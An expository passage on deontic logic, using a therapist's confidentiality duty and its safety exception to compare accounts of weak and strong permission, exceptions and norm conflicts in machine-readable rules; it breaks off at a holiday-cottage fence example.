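# Permissive norms and exceptions in machine-readable ethical rules

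## Confidentiality, its safety exception and the vocabulary of rules

A client tells his therapist that he is going to kill a woman, and names her. The therapist has a general duty to keep what her clients tell her confidential. Professions with such a duty nearly always accept exceptions to it, and a serious threat to someone's life is probably the best known. So the duty may not bind the therapist here, and she may be free to warn the woman or call the police.

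Most people can follow that reasoning without asking what form the rules have, but the form matters when a computer has to apply them. A norm is a rule that makes an act obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. A permissive norm explicitly permits an act. An exception is a condition under which a general duty does not bind, even though its ordinary conditions are met. Permissive norms and exceptions belong together because granting a permission is a common way to make an exception to a prohibition.

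### The rule and the exception

In *Confidentiality and the Professions*, the philosopher Rem Edwards defines confidentiality as an enforceable pledge to keep secret what a professional learns about a client in the normal course of their dealings. Edwards calls rules of confidentiality "middle level" rules because they rest on more basic values. He lists seven of these, including privacy, trust, open communication and the client's willingness to seek help. He is cautious about the last, because he knew of good evidence from psychiatry but no studies from physical medicine. A rule that rests on other values can be expected to have exceptions, since a competing value can sometimes outweigh all seven.

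In plain words, the two rules of the example are these:

- **Confidentiality rule:** if the client gave the information in confidence, do not disclose it.
- **Safety exception:** if the client seriously threatens himself or others, the confidentiality rule yields.

To write them as conditional rules takes three atoms, that is, simple statements that are either true or false in a given case. *Conf* means that the client gave the information in confidence. *Threat* means that the client seriously threatens himself or someone else. *Disclose* means that the therapist discloses the information. With O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permissible that" and ¬ for "not", the rules become:

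- Conf ⇒ O¬Disclose
- Threat ⇒ P Disclose

The arrow connects the conditions under which a norm applies to its normative effect. For now, the arrow is best read loosely as "if this holds, the norm supports that", because a large part of the problem is deciding which inferences it permits.

These atoms are coarse. *Disclose* leaves out what the therapist reveals and to whom, and both matter in practice. In a version of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* from the association's current revision, counselors who must disclose reveal only essential information and, where possible, inform the client beforehand. *Threat* leaves out even more. The association has changed the exception's trigger, the factual condition that makes it apply. Kaplan (2006), in *Ethics Update*, recalled that the code's wording was for many years "clear and imminent danger" and became "serious and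 foreseeable harm" in 2005. A danger can be foreseeable without being imminent, so *Threat* could be false under the old wording and true under the new one for the same client saying the same words.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can use O (obligation) as its only basic operator. A prohibition is then an obligation not to do something, so the rule forbidding the therapist to disclose is written O¬Disclose. Legal theory typically assumes the same link between prohibition and obligation, according to *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014). The definition also applies to conditional rules. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), F(p|q), or "p is forbidden given q", is equivalent to O(¬p|q). The confidentiality rule is then the conditional prohibition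 F(Disclose|Conf).

Permission also comes from O. On the textbook definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006, revised 2021) sets out, an act is permissible exactly when it is not obligatory not to do it:

P p = ¬O¬p

So the therapist may disclose if and only if she has no duty not to disclose. Anything that no rule forbids is therefore permitted. This is weak permission, whereas strong permission comes from an explicit permissive norm.

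The negation sign is easy to misplace. ¬O Disclose means that the therapist has no duty to disclose, while O¬Disclose means that she has a duty not to disclose. Under the first formula alone, she could still be permitted to disclose.

If we also assume that obligations never conflict, so that O p and O¬p cannot both hold, every therapist is in exactly one of three positions: she must disclose, she must not disclose, or she may do either. The confidentiality rule puts her in the second, and the safety exception, as written above, takes her out of it. But P Disclose alone does not determine which of the other two she is in, because it is true both when disclosure is optional and when it is obligatory. If she must disclose, she has no duty not to, so she also may. Edwards asks whether a report to the police or the threatened person should be required or merely permitted when a mental patient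 has threatened to kill someone. Those who think it should be required, as a Californian court in effect did in the *Tarasoff* case, need a stronger rule, Threat ⇒ O Disclose.

An act can be optional without being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that deontic logicians have regularly and mistakenly conflated the two. A choice on which someone's life may depend can be optional for the therapist and still matter enormously. Also, O p does not imply p, because people violate their obligations. A therapist who gossips about a client at dinner has disclosed even though O¬Disclose was true the whole time.

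### What makes a rule machine-readable

A code of ethics is usually written in ordinary prose. A computer can store, search and display it, but doing so doesn't determine whether a therapist may call the police.

Writers use "machine-readable" in several senses. OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) reserved the word for information in a structured format that a computer can process with little or no human help and without loss of meaning. It used "machine-consumable" for rules that software can act on, such as the eligibility criteria for a benefit. OECD's *Consultation on the Digital Provision of Law* (2026) prefers "machine-executable" and lists conditions, exceptions, hierarchies and legal consequences among the things such a representation has to encode. Jersey LDO's *What are the sorts of things people mean when they call their approach Rules as Code?* places the different approaches on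 a spectrum. At one end, a computer picks out the if-then structure of a text to guide a human reader, and at the other, a program produces compliance directly.

For exceptions, the weaker senses are not much use. A program could label one sentence of a code "general duty" and the next "exception" and still draw no conclusion about any client. The sense that matters is the one in which a rule has explicit conditions, an explicit normative conclusion, and a procedure that applies it to facts. Conf ⇒ O¬Disclose has the first two. The procedure has to come from somewhere else, and the simplest one goes like this:

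1. Take the list of facts in the case, say just *Conf*.
2. Go through the rules and pick out those whose conditions are on the list. Here that is only the confidentiality rule.
3. Output the conclusions of those rules. Here that is O¬Disclose.

Real systems separate rules from facts in the same way. One is PROLEG, a language for legal reasoning built on the programming language Prolog. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a case under Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which sets out when it is lawful to process personal data. A financial institution collected people's data with their consent and used it for marketing. One person withdrew consent, but the institution intended to keep processing their data. The program applied the encoded rules and their exceptions to the facts, and its output was that further processing would be unlawful.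 Because the rules and facts are separate, a withdrawal of consent changes only the facts.

The simple procedure works for the therapist as long as *Conf* is the only fact. If *Threat* is also listed, step 2 selects both rules and step 3 outputs both O¬Disclose and P Disclose. The textbook definition of P Disclose is ¬O¬Disclose, so the two outputs contradict each other. A procedure for rules with exceptions therefore has to do more than match conditions to facts.

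Before the logic can be applied, someone also has to decide whether *Threat* is true. The client said he was going to kill someone, which could be a serious threat, a figure of speech or a burst of anger. Further rules can settle some cases. Besides regulative norms, which oblige, forbid or permit, normative systems contain constitutive norms, which have the form "x counts as y". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses them to define complex concepts such as "safety" within a particular system. One such norm might be that a stated intention to kill a named person counts as a serious threat, but many hard cases would remain. In the revision text, the American Counseling Association leaves these to people, and counselors who doubt whether an exception is valid are to consult other professionals. The OECD likewise wants the elements of a law that call for interpretation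 or discretion to stay visible, so that nobody silently turns them into deterministic rules.

### A norm and the obligation it yields in a case

So far "the duty of confidentiality" has referred to two different things. One is the norm, a general rule that binds all therapists and exists whether or not anyone is in therapy today. The other is this therapist's obligation not to disclose what this client told her on Tuesday. That obligation exists because the norm applies to the facts of the case.

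*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) expresses the distinction compactly, in a form taken from a family of systems called input/output logics. A normative code is a set N of pairs (a, x), each read as "if a, then x is obligatory". The notation x ∈ out(N, a) means that x is among the obligations N yields when the state of affairs given as input is a. If N contains only the confidentiality rule, written (Conf, ¬Disclose), then the input *Conf* yields ¬Disclose, and the therapist must keep quiet. If the client had shouted the same words across a car park instead of saying them in confidence, *Conf* would be missing from the input, and the same N would yield no duty of silence.

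One norm can create many obligations. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) gives the example of a rule that a person with a positive Covid-19 swab may not leave the house for the next 15 days. Each positive swab creates a new prohibition for a particular person, with its own end date. Similarly, a therapist with thirty clients has one confidentiality rule and at least thirty obligations under it. If one client makes a threat, the exception applies only to the therapist's obligation about that client. The rule and her obligations about the other twenty-nine clients remain in force.

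*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* distinguishes maintenance obligations, which a person must obey at every moment while they are in force, from achievement obligations, which they need to fulfil only once. Keeping a client's confidences is a maintenance obligation. It begins when the client confides, and a single disclosure years later would breach it. Under the American Counseling Association's revision text, it can continue after the client's death. If there is a duty to warn the threatened woman, it would be an achievement obligation, and one phone call might fulfil it.

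The distinction matters most when rules conflict. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, hold that norms can conflict without being inconsistent, but that obligations and permissions cannot. For example, the norms p ⇒ O¬q and p ⇒ Pq forbid and permit the same act under the same condition. A legal system can contain both norms, but on their view the resulting prohibition and permission cannot both hold. The therapist's two rules clash in the same way once *Conf* and *Threat* are both true. A code of ethics can contain both rules, but the therapist cannot be both permitted and forbidden to disclose. Unless it is known which norm is stronger, Governatori and Rotolo would conclude neither the prohibition nor the permission.

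Sentences that state permissions can also be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You may park here for one hour". An authority can create a permission by saying this, while a passer-by who says it reports a permission that already exists. On a common view, only the report can be true or false. Similarly, "You may disclose this" can create a permission when a professional body adopts it as a rule, but it reports one when a supervisor repeats it to a trainee. When a computer applies rules to facts, its output is a report that disclosure is permissible given those rules and facts. The report can be wrong if someone encoded the rules badly or got the facts wrong.

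### Two questions the example raises

The safety exception can be written in several ways. Edwards puts it inside the rule, so that medical professionals should keep information about their patients in confidence "unless" one of five conditions holds, including a direct and highly probable threat to life. With only the safety exception, a rule of that form would be Conf ∧ ¬Threat ⇒ O¬Disclose, where ∧ means "and". The American Counseling Association's revision text leaves the general requirement unchanged and adds a separate clause under which it "does not apply" when disclosure is needed to prevent serious and foreseeable harm. The pair of rules used above goes further and explicitly permits disclosure. A human reader might treat all three as the same policy, but a machine may not. For instance, the version with ¬Threat in its conditions yields no duty of silence until someone has established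 that there is no threat, and few therapists establish that about an ordinary client.

A reasoner, whether a person or a program, should conclude O¬Disclose while it knows only *Conf*. Once it learns *Threat*, it should conclude P Disclose, which by the textbook definition is the negation of O¬Disclose. It therefore has to retract its first conclusion, even though *Conf* is still true and the confidentiality rule is still in the code. In classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so the therapist's case calls for a different kind of reasoning, which logicians call nonmonotonic.

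## What an explicit permission adds to the absence of a prohibition

Under the textbook definition, "the therapist may disclose" means only that she has no duty not to disclose. A profession with no confidentiality rule would therefore permit disclosure without mentioning it. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about what an explicit permission is for, since a code with no rules would already permit everything.

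### Weak and strong permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright relied on the textbook definition of permission as the absence of a prohibition when he founded modern deontic logic in 1951. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, he called this a serious error because nobody can list all possible acts in advance. People could not get drunk before someone discovered how to make alcohol, and no lawgiver of that time had a view on whether they should. So there are always acts that an authority has not regulated, or not yet, and it seems odd to say that the authority has permitted them.

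Von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it, and strongly permitted if the authority has also made it the subject of a norm. Strong permission roughly means that the authority considered the act and decided to allow it, though the permission can also follow from other norms without the authority noticing. Only strong permission is a kind of norm, and on this definition every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted.

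The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin drew the line slightly differently. As Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, explains, they give two meanings to the statement that an act p is permitted in a code α. With Cn(α) for everything that follows from the code, these are:

- **Strong permission:** a norm permitting p is in Cn(α).
- **Weak permission:** no norm forbidding p is in Cn(α).

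An act is strongly permitted if the code contains a permission for it, and weakly permitted if the code contains no prohibition of it. Defined this way, the two are independent, because a code can both permit and prohibit the same act. For example, a therapist may have one rule that forbids disclosing what a client confides and another that permits disclosure when the client makes a threat. If a client does both and neither rule overrides the other, disclosure is strongly permitted but not weakly permitted. Alchourrón and Bulygin later thought "positive" and "negative" would have been better labels, since "strong" wrongly suggests that strong permission implies weak permission.

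A code can also turn the absence of a prohibition into a permission. The old principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without law", can mean that the code permits whatever it does not forbid. Von Wright reads this as a permissive norm whose peculiar content is everything left over, and he calls a code that contains it closed. He warns against the reverse principle, that the code forbids whatever it does not permit. If a code contains no permission either to do something or to refrain from it, this principle forbids both.

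### The argument that permissive norms are redundant

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that von Wright's distinction was empty because there are no permissive norms. In steps, and following Monti's reconstruction fairly closely, the argument is:

1. A norm guides conduct only by requiring something, either that people do an act or that they refrain from it.
2. If a code does not forbid an act, people who do it break no norm, so the code already permits it.
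3. Adding an explicit permission to such a code changes neither what anyone must do nor what counts as a violation.
4. If the code does forbid the act, a permission makes a difference only by removing or narrowing the prohibition, which a drafter could do by rewriting the prohibition.
5. So obligations and prohibitions do all the work, and permissive norms are not norms in their own right.

To support the first step, Ross argued that we can imagine a code made up only of obligations, but a code made up only of permissions would guide nobody. Alchourrón and Bulygin conceded this. Ross also argued that the negation of a factual statement is another factual statement, but the negation of a directive is not another directive. For example, "You have no duty to keep quiet" does not require the therapist to do anything.

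Ross thought sentences with "may" were useful mainly for marking exceptions. Suppose a lawmaker bans hunting in some district and adds that people may hunt there on public holidays. Ross counts one norm, a ban on hunting on days that are not public holidays, and treats the second sentence as an instruction about how to read the first. The safety exception would then be an instruction to read the confidentiality rule as Conf ∧ ¬Threat ⇒ O¬Disclose. In his account, a lawmaker can also use "may" to repeal an earlier ban, and a constitution can use it to limit what a legislature has the power to ban. Ross probably saw all three uses as variants of a single function.

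Both sides accept that a permission can cancel a prohibition. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) quotes the Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who described permissive norms as subsidiary: they presuppose an imperative and abolish all or part of it. A later permission may repeal an earlier ban, or a permission may accompany a ban from the start and make an exception to it, as the safety exception does. None of this refutes Ross, who could say that the lawmaker has performed an act of repeal and that no new norm remains.

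Bulygin's more interesting reply concerns step 3. The argument seems right for David Lewis's game, in which one master commands one slave, because the slave needs only weak permission. In Bulygin's version, the master, Rex, appoints a Minister who can issue commands but cannot alter what Rex has commanded or permitted. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays, which nobody had banned. Later the Minister bans hunting all week, but the ban has no effect on Saturdays. If Rex had never mentioned hunting, the ban would have covered Saturdays too, so permitting something that nobody has forbidden can still make a difference.

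An explicit permission can protect an action from prohibitions that a lower authority adopts later. Suppose a professional association expressly permits therapists to disclose serious threats, and a clinic under its authority later forbids them to disclose anything a client says. If the association's permission ranks above the clinic's rules, a therapist may still report such a threat to the police. If the association had simply not prohibited such disclosures, the clinic's rule would bind her.

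Hansen and van der Torre report two definitions, due to Guido Boella and van der Torre, that pinpoint the mistake in step 3. A norm is weakly redundant if removing it leaves the output of the present code unchanged. It is strongly redundant if removing it would also leave the output unchanged after any extension of the code. Rex's Saturday permission is weakly redundant on the day he issues it, but not strongly redundant. The mistake is to infer strong redundancy when the redundancy argument establishes only weak redundancy.

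Monti is not persuaded and thinks we should drop the concept of a permissive norm unless someone finds better reasons for it. Ross had already allowed that permissions can limit an authority's competence, but he classed such limits as constitutive rules, which define what counts as valid lawmaking and which nobody can obey or disobey. Bulygin himself held the same view of competence rules elsewhere. On that view, Rex has told the Minister what he can validly ban but has given the hunters no norm. This seems a fair point about classification, but it helps less when someone has to put the code into a program. Whatever we call the permission, the program has to record it, because a program that stores only prohibitions cannot distinguish a clinic whose association permitted disclosure from one whose association never considered it.

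Von Wright ended up closer to Ross than one might expect. He distinguished permissions of increasing strength. Under a toleration, the authority will not interfere if the therapist discloses. If it also forbids others, such as her employer, from stopping her, she has a right. If it commands someone to make disclosure possible, say by requiring the police to take her call, she has a claim. Rights and claims add only ordinary prohibitions and commands to the toleration, so anything specially permissive must lie in the toleration. He thought a toleration was either a declaration of intention, which is arguably not a norm, or a promise not to interfere, which puts an obligation on the authority. Ross rejected the comparison with promises for constitutional freedoms, because a legislature bound by a constitution lacks the relevant power and so has not promised to leave it unused.

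### Three permissions in input/output logic

Input/output logic, with its pairs (a, x) of condition and obligation, makes it possible to compute these notions. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre defined three permissions for it in 2003, and Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic* (2023), extended two of them to a larger family of systems. N is again the set of norms that impose obligations, and E is a set of explicit permissions, which are pairs of the same form. For the therapist:

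- N = {(Conf, ¬Disclose)}
- E = {(Threat, Disclose)}

The simplest way of calculating the output, out(N, a), has three steps. Take everything that follows logically from a, collect the conclusions of all norms whose conditions are among those consequences, and add everything that follows logically from these conclusions. The three permissions are then:

- **Negative permission:** x is permitted given a if and only if ¬x ∉ out(N, a).
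- **Static positive permission:** x is permitted given a if and only if x ∈ out(N ∪ Q, a), where Q is either empty or contains a single norm from E.
- **Dynamic positive permission:** x is permitted given a if and only if there are a consistent c and a z such that z is statically permitted given c, and ¬z ∈ out(N ∪ {(a, ¬x)}, c).

Negative permission, also called weak permission, is the absence of a prohibition. Static permission is strong permission, which depends on an explicit permission. It uses only one explicit permission at a time because permissions do not always combine. For example, someone may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to drink and drive.

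The idea behind the dynamic definition is close to Bulygin's. The test for whether x is dynamically permitted given a is to add a norm forbidding x under condition a. If the enlarged code forbids something that is statically permitted, x is dynamically permitted, because nobody could forbid x without conflicting with an explicit permission.

With the input Conf, the output contains ¬Disclose as before, so disclosure is not negatively permitted. The explicit permission applies only when the input includes Threat, so disclosure is not statically permitted either, as one would hope.

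When the input is Conf ∧ Threat, Conf still follows, so the output still contains ¬Disclose and disclosure is still not negatively permitted. But the permission also applies, so disclosure is statically permitted. The therapist is therefore both forbidden and explicitly permitted to disclose. The set from which static permissions are calculated now contains both ¬Disclose and Disclose. Since anything follows from a contradiction, every act is statically permitted, including selling the client's file to a newspaper. The code already forbids something it statically permits, so the test for dynamic permission succeeds whatever prohibition we add. Every act is therefore dynamically permitted under every condition, even when there is no threat.

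Olszewski and colleagues call two sets of norms cross-coherent if there is no consistent situation in which one set makes something obligatory and the other strongly permits its opposite. The therapist's two sets are not cross-coherent, because Conf ∧ Threat is such a situation. When norms are coherent, obligation implies strong permission, and strong permission implies weak permission. Without coherence, strong permission may not imply weak permission, as in the therapist's case. In the systems they study, adding facts or obligations cannot repair an incoherent code, because additions never remove anything from the output.

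To see the three notions working properly, rewrite the confidentiality rule as Ross would, so that N = {(Conf ∧ ¬Threat, ¬Disclose)}, and keep E as it was. The answers to "is disclosure permitted?" are now:

| Input | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conf ∧ ¬Threat | no | no | no |
| Conf ∧ Threat | yes | yes | yes |
| The client is a minor, nothing else known | yes | no | yes |
| ¬Conf ∧ ¬Threat | yes | no | no |

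The third row shows how dynamic permission differs from the other two kinds. Nothing in the code mentions minors, so there is no static permission. But a clinic that forbade all disclosures about minors would also forbid disclosures when a minor makes a threat, which the code expressly permits. In the fourth row, the clinic could add a prohibition without conflicting with any explicit permission, so only negative permission remains.

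### Making the prohibition give way

Someone can write the exception into the rule by hand, but then the logic hasn't handled it. Hansen and van der Torre object that none of the three kinds of permission covers permissions as exceptions, although permissive norms in legal systems mainly serve to make exceptions. In their example, killing is forbidden, killing in self-defence is permitted, and killing a policeman is forbidden even in self-defence. A version of input/output logic with built-in consistency constraints still prohibits killing in ordinary self-defence, because it ignores the permissions when selecting which norms to use.

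Boella and van der Torre changed that step. Their procedure forms the largest sets of obligations and permissions that can hold together in the situation, checking one permission at a time. It then keeps the sets that rank highest in an ordering that someone must supply, and only norms in those sets produce output. For the therapist faced with a threat, one set contains the confidentiality rule and the other contains the permission. If the set with the permission ranks higher, the procedure does not output the duty of silence.

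Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* also gives explicit permissions priority over obligations, by shrinking the code. It uses belief contraction, a technique for removing a statement from a set while giving up as little else as possible. According to Hansen and van der Torre, the repeal of norms is what first led Alchourrón and Makinson to study contraction. The therapist's code has to stop implying a duty of silence given Conf ∧ Threat. Deleting the confidentiality rule would achieve that, but it would also free her to talk about every other client, so a sensible contraction has to keep a narrower duty.

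Olszewski and colleagues propose something simpler, which they call obligation with exceptions. An act x is obligatory with exceptions, given a, if and only if both of these hold:

- x ∈ out(N, a)
- ¬x is not strongly permitted given a

A parking ban combined with a permission to park at the weekend shows what an explicit permission adds. The ban yields an obligation not to park on a Monday. It would yield the same obligation at the weekend, but the strong permission blocks it. The therapist's case has the same form. Given Conf alone, silence is obligatory with exceptions. Given Conf and Threat, it isn't, so the extra fact removes a conclusion, which never happens under out alone.

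The second condition has to use strong permission. If it used weak permission, it would require that ¬x is not weakly permitted, which by definition means x ∈ out(N, a) and so repeats the first condition. At least in this logic, then, the distinction between weak and strong permission, which Ross wanted to abolish, is needed. Olszewski and colleagues also prove that, with obligations understood in this way, adding permissive norms can make an incoherent code coherent but never the reverse.

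They present the definition as a direction for further work, but it has problems. Suppose the therapist has a second, unconditional duty to keep accurate records. With the simple way of calculating outputs, a threat removes this duty too, because it makes everything strongly permitted, including not keeping records. The duty survives in their systems with a consistency check, because these systems never combine Disclose with ¬Disclose and don't add every logical consequence to the output. But the combined duty "keep quiet and keep records" also survives, since no permission in the code is equivalent to its negation. The therapist can only fulfil this combined duty by keeping quiet, even though she no longer has a separate duty to do so.

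The definition also makes a permission override every norm it conflicts with. In the killing example, the permission to kill in self-defence would override the special protection for policemen as well as the general ban. An exception to an exception requires priorities among norms, which Olszewski and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

All of these systems treat "the client" as if there were only one. Dik and Pichler (2025), in *Navigating Permission and Exceptions*, study permissions as exceptions in a logic with quantifiers, where a rule can cover all clients and an exception only some. They note that the combination of permission and quantifiers has had little study, and to avoid unwanted results, they had to restrict some rules of inference that look intuitive.

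### Approvals, disapprovals and allowances

A rather different account starts from what the authority will do in response to an act. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that the law prohibits an act by connecting it to a sanction. Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor, in *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective* (2023), generalise this to permission. A disapproval norm links a state of affairs to a particular disapproval, which commits the authority to punish it. An approval norm links a state of affairs to a particular approval, which commits the authority not to. Each norm has its own approval or disapproval, written α₁, δ₁ and so on, because approving of one thing does not mean approving of another. The therapist's rules become:

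- Conf ∧ Disclose ⇒ δ₁
- Threat ∧ Disclose ⇒ α₁

A state of affairs is weakly permitted if it leads to no disapproval. It is strongly permitted if it is a "licit", the weakest condition that is enough to bring about the approval in question. Requiring the weakest condition excludes irrelevant additions. For example, disclosing a threat while robbing a bank also brings about the approval α₁, but the combination is not strongly permitted because the robbery contributes nothing to that approval.

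When the client has confided and made a threat, disclosure triggers both δ₁ and α₁, so the authority is committed both to punishing the therapist and to leaving her alone. Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor distinguish four kinds of conflict, two between obligations and two between an obligation and a permission. The therapist's case is a conflict between an obligation and a permission that arises only in a particular context, since a threat not made in confidence creates no conflict. Their account identifies the conflict but does not resolve it, and they plan to look for resolutions in nonmonotonic logic.

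For Kelsen, permitting an act meant permitting both doing it and not doing it. Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor express this as two one-sided permissions and call the pair a liberty. The safety exception, as written, permits the therapist to disclose but does not address withholding disclosure, so it does not yet give the therapist a liberty.

One can also start from permissions and derive the prohibitions, which suits a designer who wants a machine to act only when it has permission. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) begins with a finite list of explicit allowances, the permission base. One possible situation is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance the other does. An act is implicitly permitted under a condition if it happens in at least one of the best situations where the condition holds. It is defeasibly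 prohibited if the premises establish a permission to refrain from it but not a permission to do it.

In their main example, a robot may cross an intersection on green, and may also cross on green or flashing orange if nothing is coming from the right. If the light is flashing orange and the robot has no information about traffic, it has no permission to cross. Crossing isn't prohibited either, so the robot could go under the weak notion of permission, which requires only the absence of a prohibition. They call an act tacitly permitted when it is not defeasibly prohibited, and advise against acting on a tacit permission alone. Their definition of prohibition also requires that refraining from the act be permitted. This avoids the problem that von Wright found in "whatever is not permitted is forbidden". Without this requirement, a rule base with a single permission would prohibit both doing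 and not doing any unrelated act.

Suppose the therapist's permission base has two entries, ¬Disclose and Threat → Disclose. If it is possible for her to keep quiet, and possible for a threat to occur and for her to disclose it, then disclosure is prohibited in general. Under the condition Threat it is obligatory, which is stronger than the exception was meant to be, because the premises do not establish that she could keep quiet after a threat. If we add that she could, the permission to keep quiet applies there too, and disclosure becomes optional. It is a little disconcerting that an obligation can depend on whether the premises state that it could be violated. Explicit permissions also make it harder to check whether a formula is valid. This problem is co-NP-complete in the underlying logic and becomes PSPACE-complete, which is generally believed to be harder, when permissions are added.

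The much older Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā also refuses to define permission through obligation. *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions* (Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi, 2025) examines the school's view that permissions always concern the less desirable option. This view fits a permission to break a fast when ill quite well, but it fits the therapist less well, because many people would think that warning someone whose life is in danger is the better option.

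### "You may tell the police or the victim"

So far *Disclose* has been a single act. Suppose the safety exception is more specific: if the client makes a serious threat, the therapist may tell the police or the victim. Most people would take this to mean that she may tell the police, that she may tell the victim, and that the choice is hers. Von Wright made the same observation about "you may work or relax". The corresponding principle is called free choice permission:

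P(p ∨ q) → (P p ∧ P q)

Adding it to an ordinary deontic logic is disastrous. Governatori and Rotolo give a short derivation, which for the therapist goes as follows:

1. If she tells the police, then she tells the police or the press. This is plain propositional logic.
2. In many deontic logics, permission carries over from an act to whatever the act implies. So if she may tell the police, she may tell the police or the press.
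3. By free choice permission, she may then tell the press.

Any permission would therefore permit everything. Governatori and Rotolo attribute the problem mainly to step 2, and drop that step for strong permission. If the code has a norm permitting disclosure to the police and no norm mentioning the press, there is no reason to say that it expressly permits disclosure to "the police or the press".

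They also restrict free choice itself. At a formal dinner you may eat or talk, but you may not talk while eating, so anyone who has begun to eat no longer has both options. Writing Pₛ for strong and P_w for weak permission, they replace the original principle with two:

- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ O¬p) → Pₛ q
- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ P_w p ∧ P_w q) → (Pₛ p ∧ Pₛ q)

If a court order forbids the therapist to contact the victim, the first principle gives her a strong permission to tell the police. If the code forbids neither act, the second principle gives her both permissions. But the confidentiality rule forbids both. If it is still in force, the first principle permits her to tell the police because contacting the victim is forbidden, and to contact the victim because telling the police is forbidden. Both acts are then permitted and forbidden, which is a contradiction. These principles assume that conflicts between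 norms have already been settled, so the exception has to defeat the confidentiality rule before the therapist can choose whom to tell.

The natural way to say that disclosure is optional, "The therapist may disclose or not disclose", causes a problem if drafters encode it as a single formula. It then strongly permits Disclose ∨ ¬Disclose, which is true whatever she does. In the systems of Governatori and Rotolo, logically equivalent formulas are interchangeable, and this one is equivalent to q ∨ Disclose ∨ ¬Disclose for any q. The second principle then makes everything the code merely fails to forbid strongly permitted. Two separate permissions, one to disclose and one not to, as in the Kelsenian liberty, avoid this.

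In input/output logic, the permission to tell the police or the victim does not strongly permit either act on its own. If the code has separate prohibitions on telling the police and telling the victim, we can apply obligation with exceptions in one of the systems with a consistency check. After a threat, the therapist no longer has a combined duty to tell neither of them, but she still has one duty not to tell the police and another not to tell the victim. The result is similar in the Kelsenian account when one approval norm covers both acts. Telling the police triggers the approval, but the weakest condition that triggers it is telling one or the other, so only the disjunction counts as strongly permitted.

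The logic of Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues lets a designer add free choice for explicit permissions without permitting everything, because a permission to tell the police doesn't add "tell the police or the press" to the permission base. Implicit permission for an act still extends to disjunctions containing it.

The safest way to write the exception is as two norms, one permitting the therapist to tell the police and one permitting her to tell the victim. In input/output logic, each permission then overrides the corresponding separate prohibition, but a combined duty to tell neither the police nor the victim remains in force, for the same reason as the duty to keep quiet and keep records. The two norms don't permit her to tell both, because static permission uses them one at a time, so permitting both requires a third norm. Sometimes only the combination should be allowed. Olszewski and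 colleagues cite a medical example in which one drug is safe only when the patient also takes another, so a doctor may give the two together but not the first alone. A profession might similarly permit therapists to warn a victim only if they also tell the police, and a logic that split that permission into its parts would wrongly permit them to warn the victim alone.

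## Exceptions distinguished from violations, limits of scope and unresolved conflicts

A therapist who tells someone what a client said to her may be saving a life, gossiping, or repeating something the client said in public. A program that records only *Disclose* would treat all three cases alike, although only the gossip is clearly wrong.

The story has five versions. In the first, the client shouts his remark across a car park, so it is never confidential. In the second, he confides it and later asks the therapist to pass it on to his doctor. In the third, he threatens to kill a woman, and the therapist warns her under the safety exception. In the fourth, there is no threat, and the therapist tells the story at dinner because it is entertaining. In the fifth, the therapist's code has no safety exception but contains a separate duty to warn people in danger, and nothing ranks that duty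 against confidentiality. When the client makes his threat, the therapist has to act against one duty or the other, and she warns the woman.

These cases differ in whether the duty of confidentiality is in force, whether the disclosure wrongs the client, and what the therapist owes him afterwards.

| Case | Duty in force? | Client wronged? | Owed to him afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never confidential | It never arose | No | Nothing |
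| Consent | Not for this disclosure | No | Nothing, if she kept to what he agreed |
| Safety exception | It does not bind her | Disputed | Disputed |
| Gossip | Yes | Yes | Probably an honest account and an apology |
| Unranked duties | Depends on the logic | Depends on the logic | Depends on the logic |

These answers cover only the confidentiality rule. Repeating what someone shouted in a car park can still be unkind.

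### Scope, consent and exception

The remark in the car park is outside the scope of the confidentiality rule because *Conf* is false. Under the safety exception, *Conf* is true but the exception overrides the rule. There is no duty in either case, but the distinction matters when nobody knows the facts.

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) encodes the Jewish rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. Being a man and praying are premises that must be proved before the duty follows, while night goes on a blocking list of things that must not be provable. Encoded this way, the confidentiality rule has *Conf* as a premise and *Threat* on the blocking list. The duty then requires proof that the client spoke in confidence but not proof that he isn't dangerous, so it applies to an ordinary client,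 as it should.

Consent is harder to classify. It resembles an exception, because the client spoke in confidence and the therapist may disclose anyway. But the duty is owed to him, and he can lift it in whole or in part. If he lets her tell his doctor, she would still breach the duty by telling his employer. The safety exception applies even without his consent. So he has no complaint when he has consented, but it is at least an open question whether he has one when she warns the woman against his will.

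### A white fence

Exceptions and violations are easier to confuse, and the standard example has nothing to do with therapy. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, imagine these regulations for a holiday cottage:

1. A cottage must not have a fence.
2. An owner who has a fence anyway must have a white one.
3. Seaside cottages may have fences.

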